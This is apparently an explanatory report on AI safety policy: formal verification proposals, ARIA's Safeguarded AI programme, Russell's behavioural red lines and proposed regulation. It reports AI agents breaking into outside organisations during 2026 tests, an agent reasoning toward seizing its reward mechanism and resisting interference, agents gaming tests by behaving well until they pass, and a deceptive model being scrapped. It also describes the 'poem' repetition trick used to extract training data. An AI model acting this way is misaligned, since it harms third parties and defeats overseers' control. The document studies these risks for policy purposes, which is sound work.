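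Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback, made a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that proofs of biological safety would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A commenter on Dickson's post replied that he had attacked a proposal nobody made. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires no simulated bodies because the machine only has to recognize sequences on a list. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but the list would not stop a new virus. Dalrymple and colleagues also make the broader proposal that Dickson attacked. In their example, the machine must reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and the world model has to relate molecular structure to disease.

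Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the general charge that the world is too complex to model. One is that an AI able to carry out a dangerous plan reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. But an attacker only needs to predict that one virus will spread, while a verifier has to be right about every genetic sequence it approves. An AI might also have an accurate model that no human can read.

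They also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. That is an advantage over testing, but the argument supports calling the result a careful estimate rather than a guarantee.

### Other limits on proof

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that proving an AI system safe would be impossible even if someone built a safe one. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who observed that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that present theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. Quantum gravity, for example, has no apparent bearing on today's computers. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't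 reveal which molecules are toxic, since that also depends on the contents of human cells.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, uses computability theory to argue that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that the popular reading of this result would make the established field of formal verification pointless. Results of this kind show that no single test works for every possible program, but engineers don't need such a test. For example, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but a program that just counts to ten clearly will. Designers can restrict themselves to programs they know how to verify, though those programs may be less capable.

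Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of her. The circuit might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, which would help if someone had inspected the hardware first.

The cost of verification is also disputed. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he thinks verified systems could not compete with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers can spread the cost of specifications and tools over many systems, whereas they have to pay for thorough testing each time. If verification cost £100 million to set up and £1 million per system, and testing cost £10 million per system, verification would be cheaper in total once there were twelve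 systems. This works only if the twelve systems can share a specification and a world model, and a model of DNA would not help to verify a chatbot.

### Is a specification a fixed objective?

People write safety specifications just as they write fixed objectives, so Russell's loophole principle predicts that a capable machine will find gaps in a safety specification too.

The usual reply is that harms are easier to specify than benefits. A level 7 specification would have to include everything people want from a computer, which nobody can write out. But a rule such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials" is short, precise and useful. An incomplete list of harms is also less dangerous than an incomplete objective. If designers forget to forbid a harm, they lose protection against it, but the omission doesn't give the machine an incentive to cause it.

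Dalrymple and colleagues add the technical condition that it must be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, so that a machine that has done so gains nothing by doing more. A requirement that a door be locked meets this condition, unlike King Midas's wish for gold, which no amount could satisfy.

The machine still has a task, and pursuing it may lead the machine into cases the specification doesn't cover correctly. The paper concedes that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop doing so when a system optimizes against it. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, only 10 of them safe, and a slightly faulty specification lets through 1 percent of the harmful ones. The verifier then approves the 10 safe plans and about 10 harmful ones, so about half of the certified plans are harmful.

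Broad definitions of harm also depend on preferences. The paper's appendix proposes, only as a starting point, that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than some default and a different act would have left her better off. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a default of 0.5, a treatment that leaves her at 0.3 harms her if another would have left her at 0.7. One that leaves her at 0.6 doesn't harm her, even if another would have left her at 0.9. So avoiding harm is a weaker requirement than doing good. But someone has to know her preferences to tell whether her outcome is 0.3 or 0.6, and someone has to choose the default. If the default were 0.65, the treatment that leaves her at 0.6 would count as harm.

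Designers can keep some of the uncertainty Russell calls for by using many possible specifications, each with a probability, and learning which are right. The paper also suggests using an assistance game as a source of specifications, with a verifier checking that the machine is provably beneficial to the human. One system would then be provable in both senses. As the paper says, the old difficulties would remain, because the verifier would have to assume some model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences.

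A written specification therefore avoids the King Midas problem for narrow harms but not for harm in general. The most serious dangers Russell describes, such as machines that manipulate people, are general harms. He now puts more trust in written prohibitions than he did in 2019, though co-writing the paper was not a return to the standard model.

### The work in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to put the idea into practice through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director and is now a technical adviser. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has replaced him as director.

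ARIA initially planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It would give the kind of quantitative guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One team would build modelling and proof tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

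That plan has changed, and Ammann gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. First, AI improved faster than ARIA had expected, so the agency cancelled its plan to train specialized AI and moved the £18 million to tools that any AI can use. Second, international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the time available. On its programme page, ARIA says more bluntly that events had falsified the original strategy's hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available.

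ARIA has also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects will finish. Its first target is now cybersecurity. In a call that closed in July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them. It opened another call on September 4, with a first deadline of October 31.

The programme's proponents still work on proofs, but mostly about the software that people and AI systems depend on, and less about the AI systems themselves. A verified operating system might keep an AI from breaking into a computer, but it would not stop the AI from giving its user bad advice.

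The best verified systems are of this kind. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers proved correct in 2009. HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used verified components such as seL4 on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system. None of these projects verified a general-purpose AI, and ARIA has not announced a verified one either.

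AI may now remove much of that effort. Tegmark and Omohundro reported in 2023 that AI could independently prove 82.6 percent of the theorems in one standard collection in 2022, up from 56.5 percent in 2020. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but expected little help with modelling and specification before superintelligence. Ammann's thesis is a bet that people and AI can write models and specifications together. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, safety depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to check.

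The thesis lists several of the critics' points as open problems. Someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it describes the system in question, as Dickson had argued. The people affected by a specification need a fair way to decide which risks are acceptable. The method should not require blind trust in AI, but how much help people can get from AI still depends on how well aligned it is.

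## What are red lines for AI behaviour?

A behavioural red line is a rule that an AI system must never do a particular thing, whatever its task. Russell uses red lines to avoid needing a general definition of harm, which researchers who want to prove AI safe have not agreed on. As he explained in his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a government can't usefully ask a developer to prove that its system is "safe", because what counts as safe depends on context and culture. But some acts are clearly unsafe, and a government can ask for proof that the system won't do them.

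Russell separates unacceptable behaviours from unacceptable uses. The EU's restrictions on social scoring, for example, limit what people may do with AI. A behavioural red line applies to the system itself, even if nobody meant any harm. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), an article Russell wrote with eight others, gives the example of an assistant that could help its user by spying on someone through a webcam. Even if the user's request is legitimate, the assistant must not fulfil it that way.

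### What Russell asks of a red line

Russell wants each line to be clear, checkable and obviously unacceptable to cross. He gives his reasons in "Make AI safe or make safe AI?", which AG reproduces with critical comments. If the line is clear, engineers can tell whether a system has crossed it. A developer can try to prove that the system will not cross the line on any input, and others can look for an input that refutes the proof. After release, a monitor can detect a crossing and shut the system down.

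If a computer program does the monitoring, its code in effect defines the line exactly, and the program may catch only some of the acts a reasonable person would object to. A human regulator can apply the looser "reasonable person" standard directly.

The requirement that red lines prohibit obviously unacceptable behaviour is partly political. Russell expects companies to spend billions on lobbying and public relations against such rules, and a rule that looks sensible to ordinary people is easier to defend. The World Economic Forum article adds that a line should apply in every country and context.

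The article lists nine candidate red lines: AI systems must not copy themselves, break into computer systems, advise on weapons of mass destruction, physically attack people, pretend to be human, defame real people, spy without authorization, pass on private information, or discriminate. Russell and his co-authors don't recommend putting all nine into law, and they admit that some fail their own tests. For example, whether advice helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person intends and already knows, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently.

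### Proof before release

Russell's proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that its system will not cross a red line. He models this on nuclear safety, where regulators define events such as damage to the reactor core, and operators must show that the expected time before such an event exceeds a set minimum. Regulators can question the assumptions behind the operators' argument.

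Suppose a reactor is in danger only if two tubes fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing that year. If the failures are independent, the risk is 1 in a million. But the tubes may come from the same factory and share a defect. If one failure gives the other tube a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the risk is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. A regulator can therefore find a serious flaw in a safety argument by asking where the tubes came from, even if the arithmetic is correct.

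Russell thinks that developers of language models can't make even a flawed argument of this kind, because their systems are black boxes. Training with human feedback makes bad answers rarer, but it doesn't let developers say confidently that they won't occur. In one of his examples, people got ChatGPT to reveal large amounts of its training data by asking it to repeat the word "poem" many times, although its developers had trained it not to reveal the data. He thinks that a company that can't show its system will stay within the red lines doesn't understand the system well enough to release it.

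Companies reply that nobody could comply with such a rule, and that China would then overtake the West. In the 2024 talk, Russell compared these companies to an imaginary aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds instead of building aircraft. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. The breeders can't meet the standard only because of the technology they chose.

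Russell would also require a detector that nobody can remove and an off-switch that stops the system after a violation. AG objects that detection comes too late if the violation has already killed millions of people. This is a good argument against relying on the detector alone, but Russell wants the detector only as a backup to the proof.

### From CogX to the United Nations

Russell had proposed most of this to the US Senate in July 2023, two months before he spoke at CogX, a technology festival in London. In his testimony, which CHAI published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he called self-replication, hacking and defamation unacceptable behaviours and said that any system showing them should leave the market at once. Providers would have to show that their systems met the safety criteria, and he would keep this requirement even if it proved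 impossible to meet.

At CogX he suggested fining a developer 10 percent of its annual revenue if its system crossed a line, which "puts the existential risk on the company" (Taylor, 2023, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*). The fine alone might not do that. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion that sees a 2 percent chance of its system crossing a line would expect to lose $100 million, which is less than a day's revenue. Losing the product could cost it far more.

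Russell made these proposals alone, and other speakers at the festival had doubts. David van Weel, a NATO official, wanted quick regulation but warned that rules based on today's AI would be obsolete in two years. Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, feared that too much regulation would leave Britain dependent on China. Roeland Decorte, who runs a health-data company, said regulators would never have the expertise to know what is inside an individual algorithm. Russell's proposal partly answers Decorte because it requires the developer to explain, but the regulator must still be able to judge the explanation.

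In December 2023, Russell told a Senate forum that developers should supply proof before release. He wanted every copy of an open-source system to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. He also noted that people can easily remove the safeguards from open-source models. They would presumably try to remove the shutdown code too, so this part of the plan seems to need hardware that can't run altered copies.

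The proposal gained international backing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. At their Beijing meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024, the participants agreed on five lines, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

- no AI system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
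- none should act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- none should be able to carry out, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* reported that the signatories included Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. They asked governments to register powerful models and to make a country's access to world markets depend on whether its rules met a common standard. They also wanted developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and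 company heads. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials were enthusiastic.

The following January, Russell told reporters in Hong Kong that the red lines had come out of these dialogues (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*). But he had already named copying and hacking in his Senate testimony, eight months before the Beijing meeting. The meeting added agreement between leading scientists from rival countries. It also set a weaker burden of proof, because its signatories accepted "rigorous empirical evaluations" as an alternative to quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A company that tests its models thoroughly could claim to meet that standard, though Russell thinks such tests can't justify any confident statement about a black box.

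The campaign then moved to the United Nations, where the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a high-level meeting on 22 September 2025. Its signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. CHAI organized the call with the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 individual signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The number of individual signatories later passed 300. Russell and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed.

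The campaign gives examples of red lines but leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Signatories did not have to agree on any particular line, which probably made it easier to sign. Many of the examples are uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, whereas Russell's original idea concerned behaviours. For enforcement, the organizers suggest a treaty, national laws, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

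The campaign for red lines asks for an agreement by the end of 2026, but the steps it proposes would by then have produced only a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. It hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The campaign held a workshop there, but its own account of progress lists no such endorsement, though it does list six workshops in six months and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries.

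One of those workshops, in London, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Another took place in Paris at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a professional association that Russell helped to found. IASEAI has made behavioural red lines one of its policy priorities for 2026. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organization of national parliaments, has also taken up the call at an event on limits for AI. These efforts show growing interest in red lines, but none of them binds developers.

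### Are the lines precise enough?

The proposals differ even on copying, which looks like the easiest behaviour to define. The World Economic Forum article forbids a system to copy itself "autonomously". The Global Call would allow replication with explicit human authorization. The Beijing scientists require both human approval and assistance, and they count a new system of similar ability as a copy. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to train a slightly better version of itself overnight, then goes home and gives no help. The Global Call's example of a red line permits this because she authorized it, but the agent breaks the Beijing rule because she didn't assist.

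An online service may start extra copies of a model when traffic rises, and a backup program copies everything on a disk. A workable rule against self-replication has to permit these copies, probably by specifying who can authorize them and for what purpose. The red line on hacking has a similar exception, since companies pay security testers to break into their systems. Both lines therefore depend on permission, which a regulator can check if the developer keeps records.

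Proving that a chatbot will never defame anyone is much harder. A developer would have to show that it never makes a false and damaging claim about any real person, which requires knowing the facts about everyone it might mention. In his July testimony, Russell described ChatGPT's false accusations against a law professor, an Australian mayor and a radio host, and wrote that systems that defame people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". Taken literally, he was asking for ChatGPT's removal. The 2025 article is more cautious and acknowledges grey areas in the law.

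A regulator must also decide how many crossings to tolerate. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and defames someone in one of every 10 billion. It crosses the line every ten days on average. To average ten years between crossings, it would need an error rate below one in 3.65 trillion. The nuclear rules that Russell admires set a minimum expected time before an accident, so they allow some risk, whereas immediate removal after a single crossing allows none. A regulator could combine the two by setting a maximum rate before release and removing any system that crosses a line afterwards, but a system could then meet the release standard and still be removed because of bad luck.

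Russell's wish for lines that are easy to check is also in tension with his hope that they will force developers to understand their systems. He expects the most useful lines to be those a simple output filter can't enforce. But if a program can recognize a forbidden answer, the developer can usually use it to block the answer before it goes out, without learning anything about the model. Hacking supports his argument better, because a break-in may consist of many harmless-looking steps, and a monitor may recognize it only once the AI has broken in.

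### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI agents entered outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached outside organizations in misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Whether these events crossed a red line depends on whose wording one uses.

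| Proposal | What it forbids | Did the break-ins cross the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, December 2023 | Infiltrating other computer systems | Yes |
| IDAIS, 2024 | Being able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously | Only if the agents could have done serious damage |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | Entering computer systems without authorization | Yes |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, example | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Doubtful, since the break-ins happened during tests |

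The first and third wordings fit Russell's idea best, and under them the agents clearly crossed a red line. The testers had authorized attacks only on their own targets, and the organizations that the agents broke into had not agreed to take part. The break-ins count even though no one at the companies intended them, because behavioural red lines are meant to cover unintended actions.

The consequences were much milder than Russell had asked for. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Axios reported in September that a US senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Both pauses were voluntary, and by early October no regulator had publicly imposed a fine or ordered a product off the market for crossing a red line.

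Removal from the market would be an odd penalty for something that happens in a test, since the system may not be on sale yet. Russell's demand for proof before release would have mattered more. A break-in during testing disproves any claim that the system won't break in, so the developer would have to explain what went wrong and show that it can't happen again before selling the system. At present, the developer decides when its own explanation is good enough.

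### Prohibitions and the loophole principle

Red lines are written prohibitions, and Russell's own loophole principle implies that a capable machine will tend to find ways around them. For instance, a machine that must not copy itself without human approval could persuade someone to approve. The Beijing line against deception covers this only where the machine misleads its designers or regulators about the other lines. Compliance with that line is also very hard to check, because a system that successfully deceives its examiners gets the same result as an honest one.

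Russell can answer that the rule binds the developer, who must show that the machine won't cross the line. Moshe Vardi's proposal, which Russell rejected in the book, made the prohibition part of the machine's goal, so the machine gained by finding a way around it. With red lines, a regulator looks for the way around before release. This is a real difference, but the proof covers only the behaviour that the red line's definition includes. A machine that is forbidden to hack into a bank can still talk a clerk into giving it the password, unless the definition of hacking includes that.

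Widening the definitions would make them vague. The Beijing rule against "unduly" increasing power concerns the danger Russell worries about most, but it is one of the hardest to apply. A trading program that makes money for its owner gains influence, and someone has to decide how much is undue. Copying and hacking are easier to define but account for only some of the ways a capable machine could escape control. In his July testimony, Russell conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. He added that a system could meet the basic requirements and still cause harm.

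Russell more or less presents red lines as a stopgap. In 2019 he thought general regulation should wait until researchers had a safe design. By 2023 they still had none, and he asked for prohibitions anyway, partly to push developers into the research that might produce one. He has not given up on a safe design. In the 2024 talk he described assistance games before red lines, and he wanted work on both.

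Both approaches also address shutting a machine down. In the off-switch game, a machine lets people switch it off because it calculates that this has a higher expected utility. One of the Global Call's examples, the "termination principle", would forbid anyone to develop an AI system that people cannot immediately shut down once they have lost meaningful control of it. The developer would therefore have to ensure that people can shut the system down regardless of what it calculates.

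Russell's burden of proof, strictly applied, would keep today's language models off the market. He said in the same talk that his group was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistance-game machine instead, so a government that adopted his version would be asking its citizens to give up a popular product for an unknown number of years. The Beijing scientists would accept thorough testing, which makes their version easier to adopt but also lets companies keep building the systems that Russell says nobody understands.

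## What regulation do the proponents want?

A red line is little use unless someone can check developers' evidence and keep unsafe systems off the market. In his July 2023 testimony to the US Senate, Russell asked for a new federal agency to do this. Developers would need a licence and would have to register their AI systems, their hardware and possibly their largest training runs. The agency would write its own rules, because Congress couldn't pass new laws fast enough to keep up. He pointed out that the EU had to add a section on language models to its AI Act while still drafting it.

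Some of his requests were narrower. He wanted people to have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, and researchers to have access to systems that might manipulate the public. He wanted no computer to control a device designed to injure people. He also wanted every system to have an off-switch that would stop any copies of the system too.

Russell told people who thought AI was impossible to regulate that governments already regulate many risky products. He added that, according to food safety experts, even sandwiches are subject to far more regulations than AI.

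Nuclear regulators can also approve a standard design, or template, that they already know to be reasonably safe. Russell hopes that governments will one day make provably safe and beneficial AI mandatory in this way, but he told the Senate that nobody yet knew enough to write the template. He added in a footnote that assistance games, which are part of his own program, are "far from sufficiently well developed" to serve as one. So the law he asked for would not have required anyone to build the machines he described in *Human Compatible*.

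### A ban on building some systems

The testimony concentrates on what developers may sell. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in Science that Russell co-wrote, would forbid them even to build "long-term planning agents" above some level of capability. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained on the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024 that such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and that it prefers whichever plan it expects to do more for a given goal over a long time. A chess program plans too, but it can't do anything outside the game, so it would fall well below the threshold.

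The main example is a reinforcement learning agent, which tries to maximize a reward that people control. Suppose it receives 1 unit a day, and each day there is a 1 percent chance that people cut off the reward for good. It could instead try to seize the reward mechanism, with a 50 percent chance of success, but it would receive nothing if it failed.

| How far ahead the agent plans | Expected reward if it cooperates | Expected reward if it tries to seize control |
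|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 9.6 | 5 |
| 10,000 days | 100 | 5,000 |

The agent cooperates if it plans ten days ahead and rebels if it plans 10,000 days ahead. Once in control, it has a reason to stop people from interfering again. To avoid this, Cohen has proposed a design in which the agent works in a sealed room and maximizes only the rewards it gets before the door opens. He admits that this design would be inconvenient for many commercial uses.

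Developers could test an agent before releasing it, but Cohen and his co-authors think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) argues that testers may have to give a system a real chance to escape to find out whether it would. They could stage a fake opportunity, but an agent that recognizes the test will behave well until it has passed. Cohen warns that fake opportunities could work for years on weaker agents and then fail on the first one able to recognize them.

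Testing still works on some current systems. For example, it exposed the deception that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra. Cohen's argument is about agents capable enough to hide what they would do, so this example doesn't refute it.

The ban needs a measure of capability that a court can apply. Cohen suggests a list of dangerous abilities, with an estimate of the computing power needed to produce them. He calls computing power a crude measure. His guess at a safe level ranged from "10 to the 20 something" operations to perhaps "10 to the 30 something". *Position* (2025) argues that regulators should instead judge agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. That test would cover a modest model that becomes dangerous once someone gives it tools and enough time, but regulators could apply it only after the model exists.

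Cohen considers systems that only imitate people safe and would exempt them. Today's chatbots wouldn't qualify, because developers also train them by reinforcement learning, so the ban would apply to them unless they fell below its capability threshold. Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid" and, in 2024, described them as weak reinforcement learners.

Cohen accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless agents. One of them could be Russell's ideal machine, since a capable assistant that plans for a person's long-term preferences fits the definition of a banned agent. Cohen says that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "magnificent", but nobody knows how to make them. He would relax the ban once researchers could show that an agent was safe.

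### A barrier or a lower speed

Russell wants other systems to be approved before release, as aircraft and medicines are. The manufacturer of a new aircraft tests it and gives the government the evidence, and no airline may carry passengers in it until the government certifies it. According to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, Geoffrey Hinton has called for a similar system modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

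In September 2026, Russell used the comparison against Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records that the two had testified together in 2023. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. InternetUA reports that he compared this to the safety car in Formula One, which slows the drivers without stopping the race. Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, having leading companies in democracies agree on common standards, and then seeking a wider international agreement.

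Russell objected that safety requirements can't depend on how much time a slowdown provides. If an aircraft takes more than a year to certify, he argued, its release has to wait. He compared the alternative to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping to have finished the tests. He told NDTV that Amodei had been heading for a cliff at 60 miles an hour and now wanted to do 40. Russell wants "a barrier across the track" that opens only when a developer has shown that its system is safe.

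If companies were two years from building a dangerous system, slowing development by a third would give them three years. That would be enough if safety research takes two and a half years, but not if it takes ten. A ban would work in either case, as long as governments kept it in place.

The two men disagree less than this suggests. Russell also told NDTV that the barrier is "really what [Amodei is] asking for" and that Amodei was right to ask. Amodei's plan also covers risks before release, which a release certificate doesn't. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so withholding a certificate wouldn't have stopped them, but evaluators working inside the company might have. Russell's remarks to NDTV do go beyond release, since he wants guarantees that nobody can even build a system that escapes control.

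IFP, a Washington think tank, combines the two ideas in a proposal on AI systems that do AI research. Regulators would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move people and computing power into safety work or applications of existing AI. The thresholds are barriers of a sort, but a company that reached one could redirect its work instead of stopping.

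### How small a risk?

A regulator who demands proof of safety must decide how much risk to allow. In New Delhi in February 2026, Russell compared AI with European nuclear plants, which must keep the risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year. According to Mint, he said some AI companies publicly put the risk of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and that engineers at leading companies had told him it was 60 or 70 percent. "So we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million," he concluded.

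The arithmetic is wrong. A 10 percent chance of extinction is 1 million times the nuclear limit, and a 70 percent chance is 7 million times the limit. A factor of 50 million would require a probability of 500 percent.

He also compared a yearly limit with what appears to be a total risk. To convert a total risk P over T years into a constant yearly risk r, use

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

| Total risk | Times the nuclear limit if all in one year | If spread over 10 years | If spread over 50 years |
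|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 105,000 | 21,000 |
| 70% | 7,000,000 | 1.1 million | 238,000 |

Even a total risk of 0.1 percent over 50 years would mean an average annual risk about 200 times the nuclear limit.

Engineers calculate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of the reactor's parts, while the extinction figures are people's opinions. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in Science, says the evidence on loss of control is only partial and experts' predictions about it differ widely. Sarah Erfani, who was on the same panel as Russell in New Delhi, doesn't expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

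Russell named no limit for AI in these remarks. A factor of 10 million to 50 million would be correct for a limit of 1 in 100 million and a risk of 10 to 50 percent, so one guess from his arithmetic is that he may have had a stricter standard in mind for extinction than for a reactor accident. A stricter standard would make sense because an extinction risk of 1 in 10 million a year still means about 800 expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion.

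Regulators would also have to specify whether a legal limit applies to each system or to all of them together. If they allowed each of 100 independent systems a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 100,000 a year.

### Locks in the chips

In his 2022 essay, Russell still expected commercial pressure to favour strict standards, but he was "less sanguine" about people who ignore the rules. A "Dr. Evil" who wanted to take over the world could remove the safety features and run the system. Russell compared the problem to malware, which nobody has managed to stop. He hoped for something less drastic than the total bans on intelligent machines in the novels *Erewhon* and *Dune*.

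A year later he gave the Senate a possible answer. Nobody can stop software from spreading, but only a handful of companies make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments could require the hardware to check every program before running it. At first the hardware might only check for the digital signature of an authorized producer, as many web browsers already do. Later it would run only proof-carrying code, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

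Russell was still making this case in 2026. According to ERR, he said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, might be capable enough within a year that releasing them would be like handing billions of people a weapon. He wants manufacturers to build chips with a lock that nobody can remove. He also wants a cryptographic off-switch, with a shutdown code that a misbehaving model can't crack, disable or leave behind when it copies itself.

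Such a switch could use short-lived permits. A chip would run a model only while it held a valid permit, signed with a secret key that the regulator kept elsewhere. The chip could check the signature, but the model couldn't forge one. If the regulator stopped issuing permits, the model and any copies on other locked chips would stop once the last permits expired. This switch could be the small, checkable module that Carey recommended.

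There are several technical problems:

- A signature shows who produced a program, but not whether the program is safe.
- Nobody can yet write a proof of safety for a language model, so chips that demanded one would refuse to run any.
- Chips already in use have no lock, and they will keep working for years.
- If permits last a month, a rogue model has up to a month to do damage. If they last a minute, a network failure could shut down every hospital that relies on AI.

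A chip that blocks every unproven program would also block ordinary programs, such as one a student has just written. If ordinary programs were exempt, the chip would have to distinguish them from disguised AI.

The politics may be harder, because whoever holds the key can switch off other people's AI. Few governments would want a rival to hold it, and a thief could use it to issue permits to anyone. Russell told the Senate that the change would be "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users". He suggested speeding it up by having software companies release new versions that run only on the new machines.

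He thinks countries can cooperate because losing control of AI would hurt all of them. His example is the ban on CFCs, the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers could switch to other refrigerants, and nobody yet has a provably safe substitute for a powerful language model. A country would therefore lose much more by giving up such a model than by giving up CFCs.

### The case against approval

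Approval can be expensive. Hinton estimated that the work needed to satisfy the FDA about a new drug costs roughly $1 billion. If AI approval cost as much, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 2 percent of one year's revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $10 million would need 100 years of revenue. Only the largest companies could then offer advanced AI, which would concentrate power in their hands.

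In his testimony, Russell replies that licensing need not be onerous: an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet around 50,000 new ones open every year. This is a fair reply about registration but a poor one about proof of safety, because restaurant permits are cheap only when inspectors already know what makes a kitchen safe. He wants AI regulated as strictly as aviation and medicine, which is likely to bring similar costs. He has a better answer in proofs that a chip can check. A small company would still have to produce a proof, but it would count for as much as a large company's and would not need a licensing authority's approval.

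Another objection concerns open models. NTIA, a US government agency, recommended collecting evidence about the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models, comparing it with set thresholds, and restricting the models only when the evidence justified it. Many academics also rely on open models for research. Cohen replied that releasing a dangerous model for study is like releasing a pathogen for study. The comparison works when everyone agrees that a model is dangerous, but people usually disagree about that.

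If Cohen is right that tests can't show an advanced agent to be safe, an approval agency has to either accept weak evidence or refuse every application. Russell would refuse them, and he told the Senate that it is better to prepare now, even if there turns out to be time to spare, than to prepare too late.

Russell's 2022 essay values the benefits of general-purpose AI at $13.5 quadrillion, using a discount rate of 5 percent a year. These figures suggest that a year's delay would cost about $640 trillion. On money alone, the delay would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome from 90 percent to more than 94.5 percent. Counting the lives at stake, a much smaller improvement would justify it. The economic case for waiting therefore depends on whether researchers would use the time to make AI safer, and Russell raises the same concern about simply slowing down.

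Some people prefer other forms of control. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, the policy scholar David Victor recalls that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies realized one bad operator could ruin them all and began inspecting one another's reactors under an informal, non-binding scheme. But those reactors also needed licences from a federal regulator, so the example shows that peer inspection can supplement regulatory approval, not that it can replace it.

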